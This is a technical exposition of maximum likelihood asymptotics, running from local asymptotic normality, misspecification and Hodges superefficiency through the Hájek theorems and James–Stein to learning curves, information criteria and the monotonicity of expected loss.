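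The theorem still holds for the Laplace distribution. The theorem requires differentiability in quadratic mean, consistency, an invertible I, and a limit on how steeply log f can change with θ. The Laplace density satisfies the last condition because the slope of its log is never more than 1 in absolute value. In large samples the median has variance 1/n, equal to the bound. The sample mean has variance 2/n, because a Laplace observation has variance 2. The mean therefore needs twice as much data to match the median, whereas for normal data the mean is better.

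A jump in the density makes nearby distributions much easier to tell apart than a kink does. For a uniform distribution on [0, θ], Lin and colleagues find that the squared Hellinger distance is approximately |h|/θ. With θ = 1 and h = 0.01, that is about 0.01, roughly 400 times the Laplace value of 0.000025. This is why the error for the uniform distribution shrinks like 1/n.

### Many examples as one normal observation

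Instead of the score, one can expand the log-likelihood itself around the truth, on the scale where n examples begin to separate parameters. For a fixed t,

ℓ(θ₀ + t/√n) − ℓ(θ₀) = t Z − ½ I(θ₀) t² + r,

where Z = ℓ′(θ₀)/√n tends to N(0, I(θ₀)) and the remainder r tends to zero in probability. This property is Le Cam's local asymptotic normality. *Lower Bounds for Estimation* derives it from differentiability in quadratic mean alone.

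For a single observation Y from a normal distribution with unknown mean t and known variance 1/I, the log-likelihood at t minus the log-likelihood at 0 is I Y t − ½ I t². If Y = Z/I, this is the same expression as before without the remainder. Vos (2026), in *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference*, traces this correspondence to Raghu Raj Bahadur's lecture notes. So near the truth, n examples from any such model carry the same evidence about t as one such normal observation. The expression peaks at t = Y = Z/I, so √n(θ̂ − θ₀) ≈ Z/I, which gives the normal limit.

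For example, suppose that 10,000 tosses of a coin give 5,080 heads, and take θ₀ = 0.5. Then I = 4, Z = 3.2 and Y = 0.8, with standard deviation 0.5. This corresponds to an estimate of 0.508 for θ, with standard deviation 0.005. By the approximation, the log-likelihood at θ = 0.51, where t = 1, exceeds that at 0.5 by 3.2 − 2 = 1.2, and the exact difference is 1.20003. Like the quadratic formula for the KL divergence, the approximation holds only near θ₀.

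*Local asymptotic normality in quantum statistics* states the result for whole experiments. The distributions of n examples at θ₀ + t/√n, taken as a family over all t, converge to the family N(t, I⁻¹). In the limit, estimating θ near θ₀ therefore becomes estimating a normal mean from one draw, and anything impossible in the normal problem is impossible in the original. The theorems on regular estimators, whose limiting error does not change when the truth shifts by order 1/√n, rest on this reduction.

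The number of examples matters only because it makes the log-likelihood nearly quadratic. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, shows that the MLE is approximately normal if the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic with a second derivative that does not vary from one data set to another. His argument does not require independent data, a limit theorem or a growing sample. The practical question is therefore whether the log-likelihood is close enough to a quadratic with a known second derivative, rather than whether n is large.

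### The variance of the limit and the limit of the variances

The theorem gives the limiting distribution of √n(θ̂ − θ₀), but n times the variance of θ̂ need not tend to 1/I. For example, it does not when θ̂ is the MLE of a coin's log-odds. Vos reports that Bahadur noted this immediately after stating the theorem, and observes that in practice people use the theorem to conclude that n times the variance does tend to 1/I.

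Rare large errors can make n times the mean squared error larger than the variance of the limiting distribution. Suppose a program averages n normal observations with variance 1, but a fault adds 1 to the answer with probability 1/n. The probability of a fault tends to zero, so √n times the error still tends to N(0, 1) in distribution. But sampling contributes 1 to n times the mean squared error and the faults contribute n · (1/n) · 1² = 1, so the total is 2 at every n.

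*Lower Bounds for Estimation* states that if √n(θ̂ − θ₀) has a normal limit, the variance of that limit is at most the limit inferior of n times the estimator's variance. For the limit's variance to match n times the estimator's variance in large samples, large errors must contribute a negligible share of the average squared error, a condition known as uniform integrability of n(θ̂ − θ₀)².

Even when the variance of the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) approaches the Cramér–Rao bound in large samples, it can be higher than the bound in small ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimates* describes a simulation of 500 samples of 20 Cauchy observations each. The variance of the MLE was 0.1225, 22% above the limiting value of 2/20 = 0.1.

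### Other losses

Very little in the derivation depends on likelihood. An M-estimator minimises the average of some loss m(x; θ) over the data. Let θ* minimise the expected loss, let H be the expected Hessian of the loss at θ* (its matrix of second derivatives), and let G be the covariance matrix of the gradient of the loss there. If the loss has kinks, H is the Hessian of the expected loss. The gradient of the average loss is zero at θ̂, and expanding it around θ* gives

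θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ · (average gradient at θ*).

The average gradient has mean zero and covariance G/n. In large samples θ̂ is therefore approximately normal around θ* with covariance

H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ / n.

Noisier gradients (larger G) increase the error, and a more sharply curved loss (larger H) reduces it. With the squared loss ½(x−θ)², the estimator is the sample mean, H is 1, and G is the variance of x, so the formula gives the usual variance of a mean. With the absolute loss |x−θ|, the estimator is the sample median, G is 1, and H is 2f(m), where f(m) is the density at the median. The formula then gives 1/(4n f(m)²), which was used to calculate the efficiencies of 64% and 81%.

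For maximum likelihood, the loss is −log f(x; θ), and its gradient is minus the score. In a well-specified model, G is therefore the variance of the score, which is I, and H is the expected curvature of the loss, which is also I. The product H⁻¹GH⁻¹ is then I⁻¹ I I⁻¹ = I⁻¹.

No other loss can do better in this sense. Take one parameter and a loss whose expected value is smallest at the true θ, whichever θ that is. Then the mean of m′(x; θ) under f(x; θ) is zero for every θ. Differentiating this identity gives H + E[m′ s] = 0, so the covariance between the loss gradient and the score is −H. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality H² ≤ G · I, and so

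G/H² ≥ 1/I.

This argument repeats the proof of the Cramér–Rao inequality, with the gradient of the loss in place of the estimator. Equality holds only when the gradient is a multiple of the score. A training objective with any other gradient needs more data to reach the same variance, and its relative efficiency is the ratio of 1/I to G/H².

### When the model is wrong

We derived H = G by differentiating an average taken under f(x; θ). If the data come from a distribution outside the model, H and G generally differ, and there is no true θ₀. The MLE instead converges to the θ* that minimizes the KL divergence from the true distribution to f(x; θ), because this divergence is the excess log loss. Halbert White gave the standard proof in 1982, and *One-bit Submission for Locally Private Quasi-MLE* (2022) restates it, with the requirement that θ* be unique.

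The value of θ* depends on the model. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The fitted centre of a normal model converges to the mean whatever the shape of the data, so here it converges to 1. The fitted centre of a Laplace model converges to the median, 0.69. Each estimate gives the best approximation within its own family.

Misspecification also makes the usual standard errors wrong. Suppose we fit a Poisson model to counts with mean 4 and variance 12. The MLE is the average count, and the model can match the true mean. Since H is 1/4, the inverse Fisher information implies a variance of 4/n. But G is 12/16, so the formula gives 4 · (12/16) · 4 = 12, and the variance is 12/n. The standard error based on the Fisher information is therefore too small by a factor of √3. One can avoid this error by estimating H and G separately, from the average Hessian and the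 average squared gradient at θ̂.

When the model is misspecified, more data brings θ̂ closer to θ* but leaves the gap between f(x; θ*) and the true distribution unchanged. The excess log loss therefore levels off at the KL divergence from the true distribution to f(x; θ*).

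## Superefficient estimators and the theorems that restore the bound

Fisher claimed that no asymptotically normal estimator can have a smaller limiting variance than the MLE's 1/I(θ). Joseph Hodges found a counterexample in 1951, and Lucien Le Cam published it in 1953. An estimator is superefficient at θ if its limiting variance there is below 1/I(θ).

### Hodges's estimator

Take n observations from N(θ, 1), so that I = 1 and the MLE is the sample mean X̄. Fix a number c between −1 and 1. Hodges's estimator is

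T = X̄ if |X̄| > n^(−1/4), and T = cX̄ if |X̄| ≤ n^(−1/4).

The threshold shrinks as n grows, but more slowly than the standard deviation of X̄, which is n^(−1/2). If θ = 0, the threshold is n^(1/4) standard deviations from 0, which is 3.2 for 100 observations and 10 for 10,000. T is then almost always cX̄, and its limiting variance is c². If θ ≠ 0, the threshold eventually falls below |θ|, T is almost always X̄, and the limiting variance is 1. In the limit, T has a smaller variance than the MLE at θ = 0 and the same variance everywhere else. The same construction works around any other value.

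### What the advantage at zero costs

At finite n, Hodges's estimator has a larger error than the sample mean for some values of θ. When θ lies just inside the threshold, T usually comes out near cθ, so its bias is about (c − 1)θ. At θ = n^(−1/4), n times the square of that bias is (1 − c)²√n, which grows without limit as n increases. Vos calculated the error exactly for c = ½. With the sample mean, n times the mean squared error is 1 at every θ. With Hodges's estimator, it rises to 2.5 when n = 100 and to 6.0 when n = 1,000. Vos's formulas also give the other entries below.

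| n | Threshold | n·MSE at θ = 0 | n·MSE at θ = 0.1 | n·MSE at the worst θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 15 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 63 |

At θ = 0.1, Hodges's estimator is better than the mean with 100 observations, 15 times worse with 10,000, and equal to it with 100,000. The region of large error moves towards zero as n grows and eventually passes every fixed θ, so the limit at each fixed θ does not reflect these errors.

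The example matters in practice because some popular methods behave the same way. With c = 0, Hodges's estimator chooses between a model with the mean fixed at zero and one with the mean free. Many methods for selecting variables in a regression make this choice for every coefficient, by maximizing the likelihood minus a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Fan and Li proved in 2001 that one such method, SCAD, has the "oracle property". With probability tending to one, it sets the truly zero coefficients to zero, and it estimates the others as accurately as if one had known which were zero. Wu and Zhou (2016), in *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection*, build estimators with this property from Hodges's rule and prove that they perform poorly for some parameter values. They also report that Leeb and Pötscher repeated Fan and Li's simulation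 with coefficients near zero, which the original simulation happened not to include, and found that SCAD did badly there.

Superefficiency also breaks the parametric bootstrap, a common method of calculating error bars. The bootstrap draws new data sets from the fitted model, recomputes the estimate on each, and uses the results to approximate the estimator's distribution. Beran proves that this approximation cannot converge to the right distribution at a point of superefficiency. For Hodges's estimator at θ = 0, the true limit is N(0, c²), but the bootstrap distribution approaches N((c−1)Z, c²), where Z is a standard normal draw that differs from one data set to the next.

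### Regular estimators and the convolution theorem

Jaroslav Hájek restored Fisher's bound in 1970 by considering only regular estimators. An estimator T is regular at θ₀ if √n(T − θ) has the same limiting distribution under θ = θ₀ + t/√n for every fixed t. This is a natural requirement because n examples can hardly distinguish these parameter values. The sample mean meets it, but Hodges's estimator does not. *Lower Bounds for Estimation* shows that under θ = t/√n the scaled error of Hodges's estimator tends to N((c−1)t, c²), which depends on t.

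Hájek's convolution theorem applies to any model with local asymptotic normality, the property that makes n examples near θ₀ equivalent in the limit to one normal observation. If T is regular, then √n(T − θ) converges in distribution to a sum

Z₀ + W, with Z₀ ~ N(0, 1/I) and W independent of Z₀.

The limiting variance is therefore 1/I plus the variance of W. The result is called the convolution theorem because the distribution of a sum of independent variables is the convolution of their distributions.

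In *The Convolution Theorem of Hájek and Le Cam*, Janssen and Ostrovski (2013) prove the theorem inside the limiting experiment, which consists of one observation Y from N(t, 1/I). Let U be the limit of √n(T − θ₀).

1. The log-likelihood ratio is I·Y·t − ½I·t², which involves the data only through Y. Once Y is known, the distribution of U therefore does not depend on t, so Y is sufficient.
2. Because T is regular, U − t has the same distribution for every t, and so does Y − t. Janssen and Ostrovski show that the distribution of the difference U − Y is then free of t as well.
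3. By a theorem of Debabrata Basu, any quantity whose distribution is free of t is independent of Y in this normal family. So W = U − Y is independent of Y, and U = Y + W.

Here the remainder is independent of the score, whereas in the Cramér–Rao argument it is only uncorrelated with it, so the result covers the whole distribution and not just the variance. For normal data with variance 1, for example, the sample median behaves in large samples like the sample mean plus independent noise with variance 0.571/n.

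The noise W vanishes exactly when T − θ₀ ≈ ℓ′(θ₀)/(n I(θ₀)), which is the expansion of the MLE. Other estimators have the same expansion, including the one-step correction of a rougher estimate. This matters in an example from Beran, where the logarithm of the time from infection to onset is normal with unknown mean and variance, and the moment of infection is also unknown. The likelihood of the observed onset times goes to infinity as the supposed moment of infection approaches the earliest onset, so maximum likelihood fails, but the one-step estimator still reaches the bound.

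Jacob Wolfowitz objected to proofs that exclude competing estimators. According to *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability*, he compared this to becoming a town's chess champion by declaring the better players ineligible. Regularity is easier to defend than the older requirement that the limiting distribution be normal, because it rules out estimators whose accuracy depends on differences in θ that the data cannot reveal. But it also excludes useful estimators, such as the James–Stein estimator.

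### Almost every parameter value

Le Cam's own answer, announced in 1952, allows estimators such as Hodges's. If √n(T − θ) has a normal limit N(0, v(θ)) at every θ, then the set of θ with v(θ) < 1/I(θ) has Lebesgue measure zero. For a single parameter, this set has total length zero, so a θ drawn from any density falls outside it with probability one. Wolfowitz noticed that Le Cam's published proof was wrong, and Le Cam and Raghu Raj Bahadur later supplied correct ones.

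The result also follows from the convolution theorem. Beran shows that if the scaled error has a limiting distribution at every θ, then for almost every θ it has the same limit at θ + t/√n, at least along a subsequence of sample sizes. This is enough of the regularity condition for the convolution form to hold at almost every θ. If the limiting distribution and I(θ) both vary continuously with θ, it holds at every θ. Hodges's estimator can be an exception at zero because its limiting distribution is discontinuous there.

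For a single parameter, *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability* narrows the exceptions further, to a set that is at most countable. An estimator that a computer can calculate is superefficient only at parameter values that a computer can calculate to any precision.

A set of measure zero can still contain the values people care about most. In a medical trial, θ = 0 may mean that two treatments do not differ, which a statistician may think quite likely. With several parameters, the exceptional set can contain whole lines or planes.

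### The worst case nearby

For every estimator and every θ₀, Hájek's local asymptotic minimax theorem bounds the worst error over parameter values θ within K/√n of θ₀, rather than the error at θ₀ alone. For squared error, the largest value of n·E[(T − θ)²] over this window is at least 1/I(θ₀) when n goes to infinity first and K afterwards.

The van Trees inequality gives a quick proof for one parameter. Spread a squared-cosine prior over the window. It has J = π²n/K², so the average of n·E[(T − θ)²] over the window is at least about

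1/(I(θ₀) + π²/K²),

and the worst value is at least the average. With I = 1 this lower bound is 0.48 for K = 3 and 0.91 for K = 10, and it tends to 1 as K grows. In the same window around zero, the worst error of Hodges's estimator tends to c² + (1−c)²K². For c = ½ and K = 10 this is about 25, against 1 for the sample mean.

For one parameter, Hájek also proved that an estimator that attains the minimax bound at θ₀ must have the MLE's expansion there, so it cannot be superefficient at θ₀. The theorem is less persuasive when there is good reason to expect one exact value of θ, because larger errors at nearby values may then be acceptable.

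### The James–Stein estimator

The converse fails with three or more parameters. Let each observation be a vector of d measurements with unknown means θ = (θ₁, …, θ_d) and independent errors of variance 1. The MLE is again the sample mean X̄, now a vector, and its total squared error times n is d at every θ. For d ≥ 3, Willard James and Charles Stein proposed in 1961

T = (1 − (d−2)/(n|X̄|²)) X̄,

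which shrinks the whole vector towards zero, and shrinks it more when it is short. T has a smaller expected total squared error than X̄ at every θ and every n.

To see why, write x = √n X̄ and μ = √n θ, so that each component of x has variance 1. The squared error of T times n is

|x − μ|² − 2(d−2)·(x − μ)·x/|x|² + (d−2)²/|x|².

The first term has mean d. Integration by parts against the normal density turns the mean of (x − μ)·x/|x|² into the mean of the divergence of x/|x|², which is (d−2)/|x|². The total is therefore

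d − (d−2)² E[1/|x|²],

which is less than d whatever μ is. The divergence is zero for d = 2, which is why the argument needs a third dimension. Shrinking helps because x is on average too long: the mean of |x|² is |μ|² + d.

At θ = 0 the expected total error is 2, however many components there are. With ten components, that is a reduction from 10, but when |μ| = 20 the error only falls from 10 to 9.84. The error of a particular component can increase even though the total falls.

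For a fixed θ other than zero, |μ| grows with n and the gain disappears, so the estimator is superefficient only at θ = 0. It is therefore not regular there, and Hájek's convolution theorem does not apply to it. The minimax theorem does apply to it, and remains true because the gain shrinks towards the edge of a wide window. For both T and X̄, the worst error over the window tends to the bound, d, as K grows, so the theorem does not distinguish them even though T is better everywhere.

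Beran calls the superefficiency at zero "a ghost" of what happens at finite d and n. If d is large and |μ|² = a·d, T's error per component is about a/(1+a), compared with 1 for the sample mean. So T halves the error when the true means are about as large as the noise in X̄. Beran also gives a version of the minimax theorem in which the window widens with the dimension to allow |μ| up to b√d. The lower bound per component is then b²/(1+b²), which the James–Stein estimator attains in the limit and the sample mean does not.

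### Information instead of variance

Vos draws a different lesson from Hodges's example: variance is the wrong way to score an estimator. Vos scores an estimator T by how fast its mean responds to θ, relative to its spread:

(d/dθ E[T])² / Var(T).

This ratio is at most n·I(θ) at every n, by the Cramér–Rao inequality for biased estimators. At θ = 0, the mean of Hodges's estimator has slope c and its variance is about c²/n, so the ratio is about n, the information in the sample. Superefficiency disappears by this measure because the squared slope and the variance shrink by the same factor, c².

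The efficiency on this scale is the ratio divided by n·I(θ). For c = ½ and n = 100, it is 0.98 at zero and falls to 0.78 near θ = 0.19. For n = 1,000, the minimum is 0.66, near θ = 0.13. This defect is only roughly in the same place as the one in the mean squared error, although Vos writes that the two criteria show the same defect in the same place. At n = 100, the mean squared error peaks near θ = 0.32, where the efficiency has risen again to about 0.88.

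After this change, efficiency no longer measures how close the estimate is to the truth. The estimator X̄/2 has variance 1/(4n) and a mean that changes with θ at slope ½, so its efficiency is 100% at every θ, although on average it misses by half of θ. Vos's scheme avoids this by using T as a test statistic for every possible θ. The estimate is then the θ at which T equals its expected value, which for X̄/2 is X̄. This works for inference about one parameter. But the excess log loss of a fitted model depends on the size of the estimation error, so anyone who uses the estimate for prediction still needs a criterion based on error. Vos's treatment also covers only single parameters in smooth families.

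In return, the criterion gives exact results at finite n. When the variance of normal data is unknown, Student's t statistic replaces it with an estimate. Vos calculates that the statistic keeps 93% of the information about the mean for n = 10 and 97% for n = 20. The loss equals about half an observation at every n, so the fraction lost goes to zero as n grows.

### Second-order efficiency

Many estimators share the limit N(0, 1/I), including the MLE, its one-step approximations and Bayesian estimates under smooth priors. In smooth models, the distribution of √n(T − θ) for such an estimator T is this normal distribution plus a correction of order 1/√n and smaller terms. Statisticians compare the estimators by looking at the 1/√n correction.

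In *A Second-Order Extension of Hájek's Convolution Theorem with Statistical Applications*, Hirukawa, Taniguchi and Hallin (2026) extend the convolution theorem to this correction. They call an estimator second-order regular if both the normal part and the correction stay the same when θ shifts by t/√n. Up to terms of order 1/n, the error of such an estimator is distributed as a second-order efficient error plus a residual. If the first-order noise W is zero, the residual vanishes at the second order too. So first-order efficient estimators in this class can differ at order 1/√n only through their bias, and they agree to that order once corrected for bias.

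The estimators of a normal variance with divisors n − 1, n and n + 1 are all first-order efficient multiples of the same sum of squares, so correcting each for bias gives the same estimator.

Differences between estimators that remain after the bias correction appear one order later. Rao compared estimators at that order in 1962, and Johann Pfanzagl and Wolfgang Wefelmeyer did so in 1978. Both comparisons favoured the MLE in the settings they covered. Rao called this second-order efficiency, but later authors call it third-order.

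Bias still matters when it is not corrected. Hirukawa and colleagues compare the MLE with the Whittle estimator, which replaces the likelihood of a time series with an approximation that is faster to compute and uses the series' frequency spectrum. In a series where each value is ρ times the previous one plus normal noise, the bias is about −2ρ/n for the MLE and −3ρ/n for the Whittle estimator. With ρ = 0.5 and n = 100, these are −0.010 and −0.015.

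They measure how stable each estimator is by the slope of its bias, which here is −2/n for the MLE and −3/n for the Whittle estimator. For a series in which each value is new noise minus ψ times the previous noise, they conclude that the Whittle estimator is always more stable. This holds only if the sign of the slope counts. By their own formulas, the slope at ψ = 0.5 is 1/n for the MLE and −2.4/n for the Whittle estimator, and the Whittle slope is smaller in absolute size only for |ψ| below about 0.36.

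## From parameter error to the learning curve

In large samples the MLE misses the true parameter by an error δ whose covariance is about I⁻¹/n. Near the truth, an error of δ costs about ½ δᵀ I δ in excess log loss on new data. The average cost is therefore

E[½ δᵀ I δ] = ½ tr(I · E[δδᵀ]) ≈ ½ tr(I · I⁻¹)/n = d/(2n),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The Fisher information cancels. Data determine some parameters poorly, but those are the parameters with little influence on the predicted probabilities, and the two effects offset each other. So each parameter of a regular model adds 1/(2n) to the loss, whether it is the mean of a normal distribution or a weight in a network. The unit is the nat, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. A model with 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples has an excess loss of about 0.005 nats. Twice the data halves it.

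Less efficient estimators have a larger excess loss. With one parameter and relative efficiency e, the excess loss is 1/(2ne), so estimating the centre of a normal distribution with the median gives 0.79/n instead of 0.50/n. For large n, no regular estimator of d parameters has an average excess loss below d/(2n). The James–Stein estimator is not regular, and its excess loss for ten normal means that are all zero is 1/n instead of 5/n.

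These are averages over training sets. For a single training set, 2n times the excess loss approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The standard deviation of the excess loss is therefore about 1.4 times its mean for a one-parameter model, but only about 4.5 per cent of its mean, d/(2n), for a model with 1,000 parameters.

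### The training loss falls short by the same amount

Now expand the log-likelihood around its peak θ̂, where its slope is zero:

ℓ(θ₀) ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − ½ n δᵀ I δ.

Per example, the loss on the training set is lower at θ̂ than at θ₀ by ½ δᵀ I δ, the same quantity as before. The loss at θ₀ averages to H₀, the entropy of the true distribution, which is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor can have. Hence, on average,

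loss on new data ≈ H₀ + d/(2n), training loss ≈ H₀ − d/(2n),

and the gap between them is d/n. The MLE fits part of the noise in its training set, which lowers the loss there and raises it elsewhere.

Hirotugu Akaike's criterion for choosing between models, published in the 1970s, uses this gap. It adds d/n to the training loss to estimate the loss on new data, and one picks the model with the lowest total. (The usual form, 2d − 2ℓ(θ̂), is this total multiplied by 2n.) If k of a model's parameters are useless, they lower its training loss by k/(2n) on average but raise the penalty by k/n, so the total is on average k/(2n) higher than it would be without them. The criterion will still favor a model with one useless parameter if that parameter happens to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1, which occurs in about 16% of large samples, however large they are.

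The correction is also small compared with the noise in the training loss. For 100 observations from a normal distribution, the average loss at the true parameter has a standard deviation of 0.07, while d/n is 0.01 for each parameter. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, point out that this noise is common to two networks if one contains the other as a special case, so it cancels when they are compared. It does not cancel for two networks of different architectures, and they advise against using such a criterion to compare them.

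Two Bayesian ways of predicting follow laws of the same form, according to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021). Averaging the predictions of all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability, gives the same two losses as maximum likelihood. The Gibbs algorithm instead draws one parameter value at random from the posterior, and its losses are H₀ + d/n on new data and H₀ on the training set. The Gibbs losses follow from the expansions above. In large samples the posterior is roughly normal around θ̂ with covariance I⁻¹/n, so the random draw adds a second error as large as the error in θ̂ itself. This raises both losses by d/(2n) and leaves the gap between them at d/n.

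### How many parameters does a wrong model have?

If the model is misspecified, the MLE scatters around the best available value θ* with covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, where H is the expected Hessian of the loss and G the covariance of its gradient. The average excess over the loss at θ* is then

½ tr(H · H⁻¹GH⁻¹)/n = tr(H⁻¹G)/(2n).

Amari and Murata (1993), in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, write m* for tr(H⁻¹G) and give the two curves as H₀ + m*/(2n) on new data and H₀ − m*/(2n) on the training set. They call the law universal because it holds for any regular model trained by maximum likelihood. In a well-specified model, H = G = I, so m* is the number of parameters. If the model is misspecified, H₀ must be the loss at θ* rather than the entropy of the data.

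In the earlier Poisson example, the counts had three times the variance the model assumed, so m* = 3. The model's one parameter overfits as much as three parameters would in a correct model, and Akaike's d/n understates the gap by a factor of three. If the counts had less variance than the model assumed, m* would be below 1.

Murata and colleagues derive the same two curves for any smooth loss, not just log loss, with or without a penalty on the weights. With squared error, a correct regression function and noise of variance σ², m* is 2σ²d, so the curves are σ²(1 + d/n) on new data and σ²(1 − d/n) on the training data. They also train the network with stochastic gradient steps of a fixed size. This leaves jitter in the weights, which raises both curves equally, so the gap remains m*/n. Their Network Information Criterion is the training loss plus this gap, with H and G estimated from the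 sample.

Kei Takeuchi proposed m*/n in 1976 as a correction for misspecified likelihood models. It is less clear whether the correction works for deep networks, because it requires inverting H, and most eigenvalues of H in these networks are close to zero. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) therefore discards every eigenvalue below some fraction of the largest and inverts the rest, so the result depends on the cutoff. The evidence came from two-layer networks with at most a few hundred parameters until *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) found that the criterion captures the gap well for networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where training moves the weights so little that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Outside this regime, a nearly singular H makes the quadratic expansion itself unreliable,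 and the learning curve of singular models has a constant λ in place of d/2.

### Checking the formula against exact values

For a few models the learning curve has an exact formula. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, derive several, and the simplest concerns a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance v. The MLE v̂ is the average squared observation. Writing r = v̂/v, the excess loss is ½(log r + 1/r − 1). The mean of log r is ψ(n/2) − log(n/2), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and the mean of 1/r is n/(n−2). So the expected excess loss is

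½[ψ(n/2) − log(n/2) + n/(n−2) − 1].

The training loss is lower at v̂ than at v by an average of ½[log(n/2) − ψ(n/2)]. Adding this to the excess loss gives an expected gap between test and training loss of exactly 1/(n−2), compared with the predicted 1/n.

| n | Predicted excess, 1/(2n) | Exact excess | Exact training shortfall | Exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 1.000 |
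| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0733 | 0.0517 | 0.1250 |
| 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00519 | 0.00502 | 0.01020 |
| 1,000 | 0.000500 | 0.000502 | 0.000500 | 0.001002 |

The prediction is 4% too low at 100 observations and about a third too low at ten. Nearly all of the discrepancy is in the loss on new data. Occasionally a small sample lies close to zero, so v̂ is far too small and the fitted model assigns ordinary observations a tiny probability. With one or two observations, this happens often enough to make the expected loss infinite.

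Models with more parameters need more data before d/(2n) accurately approximates the expected loss. A ten-dimensional normal distribution with known mean has 55 free parameters in its covariance matrix. With 100 examples, the formula gives 0.275 and the exact expected loss is 0.333. With 12 examples, the formula gives 2.3 and the exact value is 51. With 11 or fewer, the expected loss is infinite.

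### When the expected loss is infinite

For some models the expectation is infinite at every n. The coin is one, for the same reason that the mean squared error of its estimated log-odds is infinite: after n heads in a row the MLE gives tails probability zero, so the loss on the first tail is infinite. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of seeing only one side is about 10⁻³⁰. The same problem arises with Poisson counts when they are all zero.

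A standard way to remove this infinity is to add a small number λ to the count of each outcome (a different λ from the one for singular models). *Instance-Specific Sharp Convergence Rate of the Add-$\lambda$ Estimator via Feature Space Decomposition* (2026) shows that, as λ shrinks to zero, the expected loss grows like log(1/λ) times the expected missing mass, which is the total probability of outcomes that the sample does not contain. For the fair coin and λ = 10⁻⁶, that product is around 10⁻²⁹, so adding λ makes the average loss finite and leaves it at about 1/200, as predicted. When there are many rare outcomes, the missing mass is large and the choice of λ matters a great deal.

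*Sub-Gaussian Concentration and Entropic Normality of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Barnes and Dytso, 2026) gives conditions that rule out this trouble for one parameter. The parameter must lie in a bounded range, and the rate at which an example's log-likelihood changes with θ must be bounded by a quantity whose tails are about as light as a normal distribution's. The derivative of the score must satisfy a similar, weaker condition. Then every moment of the scaled error √n(θ̂ − θ₀) converges to that of its normal limit, and large errors become exponentially rare. The conditions also keep the KL divergence bounded over the range, so n times the expected excess loss converges to ½. They hold for the centre of a Cauchy distribution and for a coin whose θ is known to lie between 0.01 and 0.99.

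### Does every extra example help?

The law d/(2n) falls with n, but it is only an approximation, and the exact curve could rise in places. In *Open Problem*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) asked learning theorists whether one more training example can ever raise the expected loss. A method is called monotone if it never does.

For misspecified models, more training data can increase the expected loss on new data, even when training minimises that same loss. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, prove that this cannot happen when fitting the mean of a normal distribution with known variance to bounded data. When fitting the variance with known mean, however, they prove that for every sample size there is a distribution on which one more example increases the expected loss.

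Suppose almost every observation equals 1 and a tiny fraction equal 100. If a sample of ten contains one outlier, v̂ is about 1,000 instead of 1, and the loss on an ordinary observation rises by 2.95. In a sample of eleven with one outlier, it rises by 2.91. The eleventh observation makes the sample about 10% more likely to contain an outlier but reduces the harm of an outlier by less than 2%, so the expected loss goes up. Linear models trained with squared, absolute or hinge loss fail in a similar way. With enough data the estimate converges to θ*, so the damage is temporary.

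If the normal model is correct, the variance estimate is monotone, and this was the case that remained open until Sellke and Yin proved it. Their proof differentiates the exact formula, treating n as a continuous variable x. Twice the excess loss has derivative

½ψ′(x/2) − 1/x − 2/(x−2)²,

and ψ′(t) < 1/(t−1) for t > 1, so the derivative is below −4/(x(x−2)²), which is negative. They prove the same for normal vectors with unknown covariance, with the mean known or unknown, and for gamma distributions with known shape and unknown scale, including the exponential distribution. They also show that each extra example helps less than the one before.

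A much more general result holds for the training loss. In an exponential family, the average amount by which the training loss falls short of H₀ is the expected KL divergence from the fitted distribution to the true one, the reverse of the direction that gives the excess test loss. Sellke and Yin show that this quantity never increases with n in any regular exponential family. The argument, which goes back to the 1960s, is that the mean of n + 1 observations is the average of the n + 1 leave-one-out means, and the value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values.

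Variants of GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, derived all of these proofs. Sellke and Yin gave an unreleased version the one-dimensional question, and it returned a proof for any number of dimensions. The public version proved the same theorem on its first attempt without seeing that proof, then proved the other core results after three short follow-up questions. Sellke and Yin checked the proofs and found one mistake, a reversed inequality that nothing else depended on. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) adds that outside experts also reviewed the work.

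Their theorems leave monotonicity unproved for most other models with a finite expected loss, such as a gamma distribution with unknown shape, the Cauchy distribution, mixtures and neural networks. A correct model alone does not guarantee monotonicity. Suppose a coin is known to have θ = 0.5 or θ = 0.9, and it is in fact fair. After three tosses, maximum likelihood picks 0.9 only if all three are heads, which has probability 1/8. After four tosses, it picks 0.9 if at least three are heads, which has probability 5/16. The expected excess loss therefore rises from 0.06 to 0.16 with the fourth toss. Because θ can take only two values here, the example does not settle the question for regular models, whose parameters vary smoothly.

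Bayesian prediction with the correct prior is monotone on average over that prior, though not necessarily for each θ. For classification, Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues convert a given learning algorithm into a monotone one in *Monotone Learning*.

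## Learning from one example at a time

Numerical methods for finding an MLE usually read the whole data set at every step. Stochastic gradient descent takes much less computation per step because it reads only one example, moves the parameters slightly in the direction that makes that example more probable, and then discards the example. Only the parameter vector carries over to the next step. Even so, in smooth models the method need not lose any of the information in the data in the limit of many examples, provided that the steps have the right size and direction.

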